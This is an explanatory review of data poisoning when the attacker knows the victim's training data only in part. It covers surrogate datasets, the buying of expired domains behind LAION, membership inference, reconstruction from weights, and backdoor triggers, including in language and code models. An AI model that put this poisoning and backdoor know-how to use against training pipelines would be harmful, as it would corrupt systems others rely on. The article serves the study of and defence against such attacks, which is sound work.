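# Data poisoning by attackers with incomplete knowledge of the training data

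## What poisoning is and what an attacker may know

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters some of a machine-learning system's training examples so that the model the victim trains misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. The attacker never touches the finished model. This is a practical worry because much training data comes from strangers. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give the example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts. A user who keeps disputing correct verdicts can gradually degrade the detector.

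Many published attacks assume that the attacker can see the whole training set before choosing the poisoned data. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that much of the theory of poisoning makes this assumption, sometimes without saying so. A real attacker may have seen a tenth of the set, an old copy of it, or none of it.

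### Training, and a filter that learns from its mail

A labelled training set is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as an email, and each y is the answer that goes with it, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The victim picks a type of model with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss ℓ, which measures how badly the model does on one example. Training is a search for the parameters that make the total loss as small as possible:

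θ(D) = the θ that minimises L(D, θ), where L(D, θ) = ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; θ)

D is the true training set, which consists of the labelled examples the victim trains on, excluding the poison. Each example adds a term to the sum, so anyone who supplies examples can influence θ.

Spam filters are an everyday example. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. (SpamBayes counts words rather than minimising a loss, but an attacker can reach its training data in the same way.) If an organisation retrains its filter on incoming mail, anyone with an email account can contribute to the training set. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and the victim correctly labels them as spam. The retrained filter then treats those words as signs of spam when they appear in legitimate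 mail. With a dictionary of 98,568 English words, 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless to most users. That 1% somewhat understates how much text the attacker has to add, since a message containing a whole dictionary is very long. At 204 messages, the attack emails contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail.

The same researchers tried a narrower attack, in which a contractor wants the victim's spam filter to block a rival's bid. The contractor sends the victim spam containing words the bid will probably contain, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. In a test on 20 target emails, with 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

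Neither attacker needs to read any of the victim's training messages, because SpamBayes has a weakness that few learning algorithms share. Nelson and colleagues explain that words don't interact in SpamBayes, and that adding another word to the attack email never lowers the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. The best attack is therefore to include every possible word, whatever mail the filter has already learned from.

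### Goals and labels

The dictionary attack is indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to lower overall accuracy. Hiding one rival's bid is targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong answer on a chosen input and would prefer that nobody notice any other change. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* describes a more modern version.

In that 2025 paper, a business or political group adds fake likes, shares and comments to a social network so that the recommendation algorithm shows the group's posts to particular users without changing anyone else's feed.

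A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, gives the example of a street-sign classifier that reads signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign carrying the trigger for a speed limit. The attacker usually picks a small share of the training images at random, replaces each with a doctored version, and gives them all the label the attacker wants. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) sets out this procedure formally. A backdoor also requires more of the attacker than other poisoning does, because someone has to put the trigger on the input once the model is in use.

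Poisoned examples also differ in whether someone checking their labels would notice an error. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used mislabelled poison. They trained a classifier on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, then added one image of the first digit labelled as the second and adjusted its pixels to do as much damage as possible. In their example runs, that image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

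Attackers often have no control over labels. A malware author can submit a file to a detector's training set, but Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) observe in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that the engineers who train the detector decide whether to label it malicious. An attacker in this position can use clean-label poison, whose labels look correct to a human checker. An example is a very slightly altered picture of a dog with the label "dog". Cinà and colleagues note that indiscriminate clean-label attacks on deep networks assume control of a large share of the training set, which they consider a very demanding assumption.

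### The attacker's problem

Call the poison P, and let k be the poison budget, the number of examples the attacker can add. The attacker then faces one optimisation problem with another inside it:

choose P, with at most k examples, to maximise A(θ(D ∪ P)),

where θ(D ∪ P) is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

The lower line is the victim's ordinary training, run on the true training set together with the poison. The upper line is the attacker's choice, and A is a score for how well the resulting model serves the attacker. In indiscriminate poisoning, A is the model's loss on clean examples held back for testing. In targeted poisoning it measures how close the model comes to the wrong answer on the chosen input, usually with a further term that rewards good behaviour everywhere else. For a backdoor the attacker computes the same thing on inputs that carry the trigger. (An attacker who alters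 existing examples, and doesn't add new ones, also removes something from D, but the structure stays the same.)

Solving the problem takes a lot of computation because the attacker can't tell what a candidate poison P does without working out how it would change the trained model. The answer also depends on D, because the victim trains on P and D together and the effect of any given poison depends on the other training data. This is true even though D doesn't appear in the attacker's aims.

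A toy example without labels shows how. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at any reading above the average of its training readings. There are 99 training readings with an average of 10, and the attacker can add one more. To get a reading of 10.5 past the detector, the attacker must raise the average to 10.5, so the 100 readings must add up to 1,050. The original 99 add up to 990, so the attacker adds a reading of 60. An attacker who hasn't seen the readings and believes their average is 10.2 would add 40.2 by the same calculation. That raises the true average only to about 10.3, so a reading of 10.5 still sets off the alarm. An attacker who wrongly believes the average is 9.8 adds 79.8, which raises the true average more than necessary, and the 10.5 reading passes.

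So a wrong guess doesn't always hurt, and its direction can matter as much as its size. An attacker with no fear of discovery could plant 1,000 and would need to know almost nothing about D. For this detector, only the number of readings in D and their average matter, so a guess that matches both works as well as D itself, even if it contains none of the true readings. A neural network's training data can't be summarized so briefly, which is why so much of the evidence on this question comes from experiments.

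An attacker without D has to use other data in its place. The method Biggio and colleagues published in 2012 starts by training a classifier on the victim's own data. They called the attacker's access to those data "generally, an unrealistic assumption" and added that a real attacker could use a surrogate set drawn from the same distribution. Muñoz-González and colleagues write D̂ in the formula for the surrogate dataset, the labelled data the attacker uses in place of the true training set. They split D̂ in two. In the lower line, the attacker trains a surrogate model on one part to predict how the victim's model will behave, and in the upper line, the attacker uses the other part to measure the damage. A poor surrogate dataset can therefore mislead the attacker about both what the poison does to the model and how much harm results.

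P̂ denotes the resulting poison. The attacker has tested it on θ(D̂ ∪ P̂), but the victim trains θ(D ∪ P̂). The poison transfers if it also works on the victim's model.

### What the attacker may know

Attackers can be ignorant of D in several ways, and the spam filter serves to tell them apart.

| What the attacker knows of D | In the spam-filter case | What can serve as D̂ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole set (a data-aware attacker) | Every message the filter trains on, with its label | D itself |
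| Some of the examples (a partially aware attacker) | The messages that went to a shared mailing list | The known messages, perhaps with other mail to fill the gaps |
| A noisy or outdated copy | Last year's backup, or a copy with some labels wrong | That copy |
| Similar data from elsewhere | Another company's mail | That company's mail |
| The distribution only (a data-oblivious attacker) | How likely every possible message is, but none of the messages that arrived | A fresh sample from the distribution |
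| Nothing (a blind attacker) | Neither the messages nor what mail of this sort is like | Nothing in particular |

The overlap is the share of D that also appears in D̂. It is 100% in the top row and zero, apart from coincidental matches, in the bottom three rows.

An attacker in one row of the table may know more than the attacker above in some respects and less in others. The data-oblivious attacker knows the distribution perfectly and can draw as many practice sets from it as they like, but doesn't know which examples the victim has. Deng and colleagues formalize this as a game in which the attacker must commit to the poison before the victim's data exist. An attacker who holds 2% of the true examples knows something the data-oblivious attacker doesn't, but may have a much poorer idea of the rest. In practice, nobody knows a distribution of emails perfectly, and someone who has scraped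 a lot of similar mail can at best come close.

Terminology varies between papers. In *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners*, Beatson, Wang and Liu (2016) introduced the term "blind" for an attacker who observes neither the training set nor any parameter of the distribution behind it. They called an attacker who knows the distribution but not the examples "informed", while Deng and colleagues call that same attacker "oblivious".

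The most common labels for attackers are imprecise because they mix knowledge of the data with knowledge of the model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture, its parameters and the training data. A black-box attacker knows none of these and can only query the model. A grey-box attacker knows some of this information, "such as the architecture or a subset of the training data". The grey-box label therefore covers both an attacker who knows the architecture but has no data and one who has half the data but doesn't know the architecture.

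Other authors classify attacker knowledge differently. Cinà and colleagues classify attacks that use a surrogate dataset as "black-box", but note that these attacks assume partial knowledge of the data, the model or both. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), "black-box" means that the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning process, though this attacker changes labels in the training set itself. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and the objective function, but calls this "Limited Knowledge" because the attacker doesn't know which defence the victim uses. For Muñoz-González and colleagues, limited knowledge typically means that the attacker doesn't have the training data.

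Some researchers distinguish between these kinds of knowledge. Muñoz-González and colleagues use separate names for attacks with surrogate data and attacks with a surrogate learner, and knowledge of the training examples is a separate dimension in the FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues. These kinds of knowledge can't be completely separated, because the victim's trained parameters depend on D, and an attacker without D usually has to estimate them too.

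Assuming that the attacker knows everything is still sensible for some purposes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the data, the architecture and the parameter values at every step of training. A guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against any less informed attacker with the same budget. But a successful attack under the same assumption doesn't show what a less informed attacker could do. Deng and colleagues ask whether hiding the training set can help the defender.

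Both versions come down to how much success the attacker loses as D̂ moves away from D. Let S(P, D) be the attack success rate, the share of trials in which a victim who trains on D ∪ P ends up with a model that does what the attacker wanted. Then

success lost = S(P, D) − S(P̂, D)

where the attacker computes P from the true training set and P̂ from the guess. For the comparison to be fair, both attackers need the same method, the same budget and the same knowledge of the model. "Moves away" needs care as well. Overlap is easy to count, but the detector in the toy case lost nothing at zero overlap, and a copy of D with every example present and a third of the labels wrong might be a poor guess.

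Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object that researchers usually average an attack's success rate over randomly chosen targets, which can hide the fact that some targets are far harder to poison than others. If the average falls from 80% to 60%, the attack may have become slightly less likely to succeed on every target, or it may now always fail on one target in five where it used to always succeed.

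## Where guesses about the training data come from

Most of what an attacker can use to build D̂ comes from public datasets, and some comes from developers' own disclosures and occasional leaks. If the victim has already released a model, the attacker can also look for traces of the training data in it. Even good sources are usually incomplete, so the attacker may not know which examples the victim kept, how it labelled and cleaned them, in what proportions it mixed datasets, or what it has added since.

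### Public datasets

The attacker's task is easiest when the victim trains on a dataset that anyone can download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, give some idea of how often people reuse such data. WikiQA, a question-answering dataset built from English Wikipedia, had more than 30,000 downloads, and Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model. Suppose a company takes an existing model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller dataset) using a public benchmark. An attacker who learns which benchmark the company used can download the same examples and labels. The overlap between the attacker's copy and the company's training data could be close to 100%, though it falls if the company also used private records.

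Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, maintainers of the largest image datasets publish a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, and every user downloads the images separately. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million captioned images. Carlini and colleagues point out that outsiders can see from such a list exactly which parts of the web will end up in training sets. They estimated that in 2023 anyone could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or in the similar COYO-700M, by buying $60 worth of expired web domains. Developers also train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and the researchers found that they could forecast when a given article would be copied.

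Carlini and colleagues tested a poisoning attack by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M. They couldn't change the captions, so they used the published list to find images whose captions suited the attack. In 60% of cases, the resulting model gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

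The list still isn't the true training set. Carlini and colleagues compared the November 2021 release of LAION-400M with copies they downloaded the following April and August. 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, more than two in five in each case. Their similarity threshold was strict, so these counts may include many slight alterations. Other addresses stop working. *Theia* (2026) describes an attempt to collect 100,000 intact images from Incidents1M, a labelled dataset that also consists of addresses. The first 100,000 addresses would have yielded far fewer images than that, because an unpredictable share of the links were dead. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes that researchers who use copies of LAION are probably working with different subsets of it. An attacker who downloads the images on the list today therefore gets a somewhat different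 dataset from a victim who downloaded them two years ago.

The victim also may not use the whole list. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains and logged who requested images from them. People downloaded the billion-image datasets less often than smaller recent ones, because they rarely want all of a very large dataset and instead take a subset, such as LAION-Aesthetics. An attacker who knows only that the victim "used LAION" may have a list many times longer than D and not know which entries the victim used.

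Some of this has changed since the researchers warned the maintainers. Six of the ten datasets they studied now have integrity checks, which let users detect when an image has changed since it was listed. But three large datasets published after the paper first appeared have none. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner was serving advertisements.

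### What developers disclose

Many public datasets come with a dataset card, a short document that typically describes where the data came from, how many examples there are and what the labels mean. A card is useful to an attacker who knows which dataset the victim used, but developers of large models often don't reveal this. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase and colleagues (2024) call the pretraining data of the strongest models a trade secret.

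Two laws now require some disclosure of training data. One is the EU AI Act, whose Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks providers to name the large public datasets they used. For web data they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. They can give the overall size of the data in broad ranges.

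California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems offered to the public in the state. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, the period of collection and whether collection is continuing. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data and whether they used synthetic data.

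A developer can fill in the Californian list without identifying a single example, even though the list covers most of the subjects an attacker is missing information about. For example, the developer can state that it removed some documents without saying which ones. The European list of domains is more specific, but a domain can hold millions of pages, and the summary doesn't show which pages were kept after filtering or how often they were used in training. Both laws therefore help an attacker choose which similar data to collect, but reveal much less about how those data overlap with D. A company's in-house spam filter or fraud detector would normally fall outside both laws.

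### Leaks

A leak can in principle reveal D itself, though the documented cases are less clear-cut. In September 2023 the security firm Wiz reported that Microsoft researchers sharing open-source training data for image recognition had published a link that opened their entire storage account. The link exposed 38 terabytes of files, including backups of two employees' computers, and also allowed visitors to overwrite files. An attacker who can overwrite a training set has little need to guess what is in it.

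In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, had kept documents about its work for Google, Meta and xAI online, where anyone with the link could open them. Such documents mostly explain how contractors should write or judge examples. An attacker could learn a good deal from them about the labels in D, but would see few of the examples. Someone scraping similar data from the web would lack this information about the labels.

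No one has publicly documented a case of an attacker using leaked training data to craft poison. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since successful poisoning is meant to go unnoticed. A leaked copy also becomes outdated if the victim keeps collecting data, like the old backup in the spam-filter example.

### Testing whether an example was used

An attacker who learns about D from a trained model is too late to poison that model. The knowledge is useful only if the victim trains again on much of the same data, as operators of spam filters and malware detectors regularly do.

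Some parts of a release reveal only statistics about the training data. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a tokenizer that the developer builds from a sample of text. A common method starts with very small pieces and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were frequent. Hayase and colleagues used that order to estimate the mixture of languages and kinds of text that would produce it. For the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, they estimated that 48% of the text Meta had used to extend an earlier tokenizer was not in English and 30% was code.

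This gives an attacker a rough estimate of the mixing proportions, which public lists and legal summaries largely omit. But the estimate describes the tokenizer's training data, and the developer may have trained the model on a different mixture. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) also calls the method's output inherently coarse, because it gives proportions only for whole categories such as languages or sources.

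In membership inference, an attacker who already holds a record tries to determine whether it was in the training dataset (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026, *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*). The simplest tests use the model's loss, which tends to be lower on examples it was trained on. Because the attacker must already have the examples, the method can only sort candidates, such as the images on a public list, into those the victim probably used and those the victim probably didn't.

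How well this works depends on the pile. Let p be the share of candidates that really are in D. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of those that the test flags, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of the other candidates that it flags by mistake. Then the share of flagged examples that really are in D is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a test flags 20% of the candidates that are in D and 1% of those that aren't. If 10,000 of 100,000 candidates are in D, it flags 2,000 members and 900 others, so its precision is 69%. If only 1,000 are in D, it flags 200 members and 990 others, and its precision drops to 17%.

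Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) use this formula in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. They require a precision of at least 95% when 10% of the candidates are members. They also require the test to work on an accurate model that hasn't overfitted, meaning it does about as well on new data as on its training data, and to take much less computation than training the victim's model. They conclude that these tests are a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions.

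A poisoner can manage with less than 95%. In the first example above, the test raises the share of true examples in the pile from 10% to 69%, which might make a much better guess. But it also discards 8,000 of the 10,000 true examples, so the guess overlaps less with D. The flagged examples may also be unusual. Jebreel and colleagues note that some examples remain detectable even when a model hasn't overfitted, and there is no reason to expect these to be typical of D.

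The bigger difficulty is that the strongest tests already require something close to a good guess about the training data. To run the test called LiRA, an attacker trains many reference models, some with the candidate example and some without it, and checks which group the victim's model resembles. This works best if the reference models are trained much as the victim's was. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that when the attacker can't arrange that, LiRA identified only 0.17% of the training examples on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with no false positives allowed. The paper's own method, which trains no reference models, did substantially better.

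Membership in a language model's training data is also hard to test. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied LiRA to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The test did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

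An attacker can also mislead membership tests deliberately, as *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows for language models. Under the paper's definition, a text is a member if the training set contains it or something sufficiently similar. The attacker replaces a few training texts without changing whether the target counts as a member. To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker looks for a replacement that is not similar enough to the target to count but affects the test as a similar text would. To hide a member, it can be enough to replace one similar text with another, carefully chosen one. In the paper's experiments, which covered only fine-tuning, existing tests did much worse than random guessing under this attack. The paper also proves that a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its robustness to this kind of manipulation.

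Mangaokar and colleagues were concerned with copyright disputes and audits, but their result also matters to a poisoner, because a test that does worse than random would fill D̂ with the wrong examples. A victim could in principle plant texts to cause this, although the paper doesn't test that defence.

### Reconstructing data from a model

Reconstruction is more ambitious, since the attacker starts with no candidates and tries to recover the training examples from the model. One well-known method uses a mathematical property of certain neural networks. If training on a two-class problem continues long enough, the direction of the parameters θ approaches one that satisfies

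θ = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most strengthen the correct answer on that example, and the λs are weights. The attacker knows θ and searches for inputs and weights that satisfy the equation. Examples that the network classifies with more than the minimum confidence have a weight of zero, so the method can't recover them.

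Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the equation has far too many solutions to identify the training data. The attacker sees only a sum, and many sets of examples can produce the same sum. In one dimension, for example, an input of 5 with weight 2 contributes 10, and so do inputs of 4 and 6, or 1 and 9, with weight 1 each. Similarly, in the network, the attacker can split one example into two or merge two into one and still satisfy the equation, as long as the replacements activate the same neurons and get the same classification as the originals. If the training examples don't span the whole space of possible inputs, infinitely many false training sets satisfy the equation for a two-layer network, and some of them are arbitrarily far from the true one.

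Refael and colleagues find that networks trained more thoroughly, and so closer to satisfying the equation exactly, are less susceptible to reconstruction. Prior knowledge of what the data look like makes reconstruction easier. In their experiments on artificial data and on CIFAR, reconstructions got worse as the attacker's knowledge of the range in which the data lie became less accurate. The proofs concern one family of attacks, so they don't rule out other ways of recovering data. They also don't rule out reconstruction by attackers who know, for instance, that a model was trained on faces, and most real attackers would know something of the sort.

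### Stand-ins that look nothing like the original

Guessed training examples may be useful to a poisoner even if they differ from the true ones, as long as a surrogate model trained on them responds to poison as the victim's model would. Distance from the true examples is therefore the wrong measure for poisoning, though it is the right one for privacy.

In *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with an arbitrary image and adjusted its pixels until the model confidently assigned it to a chosen class. The resulting images mostly looked unlike the training images, but the researchers maintain that they serve the same purpose in training a network. Their evidence is thin. They write that networks trained with the original and the reconstructed images reach comparable accuracy, but they give no figures, and the wording could mean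 that they trained one network on both sets together. In that case, the original images might account for the accuracy.

The reconstructed images made their attack on a face-recognition model more effective, but that attack doesn't involve data poisoning. The attacker downloads a finished model, alters its parameters and uploads it again, using the images to keep the model behaving normally on other inputs. Preserving a model's existing behavior is probably easier than predicting the result of a future round of training on poisoned data.

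Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*. They trained a model on public data, then trained it further on images reconstructed from a target model, and measured how well it classified the target's training data. Using 50 or 100 reconstructed images per class instead of 10 tended to make results slightly worse. The reconstructions used an image generator trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. Most of the experiments used a dataset whose labelled images also came from ImageNet, so this attacker had unusually good prior knowledge.

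The best evidence that an attacker can find a useful stand-in for private training data comes from language models. Many developers release a model's parameters from both before and after fine-tuning but keep the fine-tuning data private. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) subtract the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones to find the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. They have the fine-tuned model label a large collection of public text. Then they compute how training on each text would move the original model, and select texts one at a time so that their combined effect points in the same direction as the real change.

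The researchers picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages in this way and trained a new model on them. The table gives the model's accuracy on three classification tasks.

| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Expert benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

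The chosen passages closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the benchmark on AG News, but well under half of it on the other two tasks. All the figures may be a little high, because Morris and colleagues used a validation set to pick the best version of each new model, and an attacker without the real data might not have one.

The chosen passages were barely more similar to the real training data than the random ones. On AG News, one measure of distance from the real data was 1.07 for the chosen passages and 1.11 for the random ones, but accuracy was 14 percentage points higher with the chosen passages. A model can therefore learn much of the same task from a guess that contains none of the true examples and hardly resembles them. Morris and colleagues didn't test whether poison crafted using such a guess would also work on a model trained on the real data.

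## How poison is made from a guess, and why it can still work

An attacker with a guess D̂ at the training data can test the attack by training a surrogate model on D̂ together with some candidate poison. The attacker checks how the surrogate behaves, adjusts the poison and trains again until the surrogate behaves as intended, then plants the poison where the victim will collect it. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that the poison must affect the victim's model as it affected the surrogate. The attacker usually can't watch the victim's training run, and so can't correct mistakes in the guess.

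### Standing in for the victim's data

The idea goes back to the attack on SpamBayes that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* in 2008. Biggio and colleagues cited that paper in 2012 when they suggested using a surrogate set.

Nelson and colleagues could work out the best attack from SpamBayes's scoring formula, so they didn't need a surrogate model. Their attacker still has to guess the victim's vocabulary. The researchers represent what the attacker knows as the probability that each word will appear in the victim's next legitimate email. An attacker who knows nothing treats every possible email as equally likely, which leads to the dictionary attack. An attacker who knows the exact text of the next email needs to send only the words in it.

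Most attackers know something about the victim's mail but not everything, and their attacks work better when their stand-in for that mail resembles it more closely. Nelson and colleagues compared their English dictionary with a list of the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The two lists had about 61,000 words in common. The Usenet list was shorter, but it made the filter misclassify significantly more legitimate mail because it included the slang and common misspellings that people use in emails but dictionaries leave out.

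Few learning algorithms are as easy to analyse as SpamBayes, and for the others the attacker has to train something. Muñoz-González and colleagues gave this version of the attack its usual definition in 2017, under the name "limited knowledge with surrogate data". With their symbol for the parameters changed to θ, the attacker's knowledge consists of four items:

(D̂, X, M, θ̂)

X is the set of features, meaning the numbers into which the victim converts each email or file, and M is the learning algorithm. A hat marks the attacker's estimates. The attacker therefore knows X and M exactly, has surrogate data D̂ from a similar source, and estimates the victim's parameters by training on those data. This attacker is still well informed, since someone who wants to poison a company's fraud detector may not know which features it uses, and without them can't write D̂ in the right form.

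*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, a 2026 paper on models that process code, follows much the same procedure. The attacker collects public code, trains surrogate models on one part of it and uses a separate part to design the triggers. The victim may collect only some of the poisoned examples, so the attacker also doesn't know exactly how much poison will reach the training data. The paper treats transfer from one dataset to another as a fundamental difficulty for this kind of attack.

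### A worked example

A very simple classifier shows what can go wrong. It assigns each number to the class with the nearer mean. Class A has a mean of 0, and class B has 90 points with a mean of 10, so the boundary is at 5, halfway between the means. The attacker's target is the number 4, which the classifier puts in class A and the attacker wants in class B.

Suppose the attacker adds k points with the value 0 and the label B. The points labelled B still add up to 900, but there are now 90 + k of them, so their mean falls to 900 / (90 + k) and the boundary falls to half of that. The boundary drops below 4 once 90 + k exceeds 112.5. An attacker who can see D therefore adds 23 points, which puts the boundary at 3.98.

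Now suppose the attacker can only guess the data, and the guess also has 90 points in class B but has class means of −0.1 and 9.8. By the same calculation, the attacker expects the boundary to be at (−0.1 + 882 / (90 + k)) / 2.

| Poison points | Boundary predicted from the guess | Boundary on the true data | Class of the target on the true data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.03 | 4.17 | A |
| 19 | 3.996 | 4.13 | A |
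| 22 | 3.89 | 4.02 | A |
| 23 | 3.85 | 3.98 | B |
| 24 | 3.82 | 3.95 | B |

The attacker concludes that 19 points are enough, but the attack fails. If the attacker allows a margin of about a quarter and adds 24, the attack succeeds.

The errors in the guess were only 0.1 and 0.2, and the classes are 10 apart. The errors mattered so much because the attacker stopped adding poison as soon as the surrogate gave the wanted answer, which left no margin. If both errors had gone the other way, with means of 0.1 and 10.2, the attacker would have added 27 points and succeeded with four to spare. The attacker can't tell from the guess which way the errors go, but can add more poison than the surrogate requires as a precaution. This uses up budget and may attract attention. It also doesn't help an attacker who can add only 22 points, which is too few even with perfect knowledge of D.

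The attacker's guess led them to use the wrong amount of poison but the right kind, because zeros labelled B pull the boundary down whether B's mean is 9.8 or 10. With a single feature, the attacker only has to choose whether to move the poison up or down, and a poor guess is usually enough for that. With an image, the attacker has to decide what to do with each of hundreds of features.

### Choosing a direction

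Biggio and colleagues adjusted the pixels of their mislabelled digit in many small steps. Each step followed the gradient, a list with one number per pixel that gives the direction in which a small change would most increase the model's loss on held-out images. The poison affects that loss only through training, so the gradient has two factors:

effect of the poison on the loss = (effect of the poison on θ) × (effect of θ on the loss)

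The second factor is easy to compute, but the first is hard because it measures how the trained model would differ if one of its training examples were slightly different. Biggio and colleagues found a formula for this factor in support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap on either side. If the poison moves only a little, the parameters shift predictably to remain optimal. The attacker computes this shift from the training examples that lie exactly on the edge of the gap, so the guess has to reproduce those examples well.

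In the resulting poison, the bottom of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, and the lower part of a 9 became rounder, like an 8. Biggio and colleagues knew the training images and didn't test a surrogate set. But these changes seem to reflect what digits look like in general, which is some reason to expect that another sample of 100 images would have led to similar poison.

Their formula doesn't extend to neural networks, because it would require training them to near-perfect precision and doing very large calculations. Muñoz-González and colleagues got around this by training the network for a limited number of steps, then working backwards through those steps to calculate how the poison had affected each one. They also extended poisoning from two classes to many. In a test on all ten digits, using a linear model, they tried to get 8s classified as 3s. When they poisoned less than 4%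 of the training set, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%.

The attacker in these experiments had the true training set. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested transfer only between learning algorithms, so their results show what an attacker loses by not knowing M. They trained spam and ransomware detectors on 100 examples each and added up to 20 poison points. With the right algorithm, and about 15% of the training data under the attacker's control, the error rate on spam rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a small neural network. (A linear classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and compares the total with a threshold.)

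Poison made for one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other and noticeably harmed the neural network, though less. Poison made for the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. So poison transferred better from the simpler surrogates, even though the neural network was more powerful.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* They first develop it for evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model, not the training data, and then apply the same reasoning to poisoning.

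Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss on held-out examples with respect to the poison's features, and let ĝ be the gradient the attacker computes from the surrogate. If the attacker moves the poison a short distance ε in the direction of ĝ, the victim's loss rises by approximately

ε × |g| × cos φ

where |g| is the length of g and φ is the angle between g and ĝ. An attacker who knew the victim's model would move along g itself and raise the loss by ε × |g|. The ratio between the two is the gradient alignment:

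R = cos φ = (g · ĝ) / (|g| × |ĝ|)

Suppose the poison has two features, and the gradient is (3, 4) for the victim and (4, 3) for the surrogate. Then R is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the attacker does 96% of the damage that full knowledge would allow. If the angle between the gradients is 60 degrees, the attacker does half the damage, and at 90 degrees the attacker does none. At larger angles, the poison lowers the victim's loss.

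The length of ĝ cancels out, so an attacker whose surrogate greatly exaggerates the damage can still move the poison in exactly the right direction, just as the attacker in the nearest-mean example chose the right kind of poison but too little of it. The length of g does matter, but it depends on the victim's model, not on the guess. Demontis and colleagues use it to measure how vulnerable a model is to begin with.

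Two random directions in the space of 784-pixel images typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, positive or negative. If a surrogate's gradient points anywhere near the victim's, the two models must have learned something in common.

The formula assumes the loss is linear, which is reasonable for one small step. A real attack takes many steps, and the two gradients can diverge. The attacker also can't check R, because computing g requires the victim's model. Alignment is therefore more useful for explaining why an attack transferred than for predicting whether one will.

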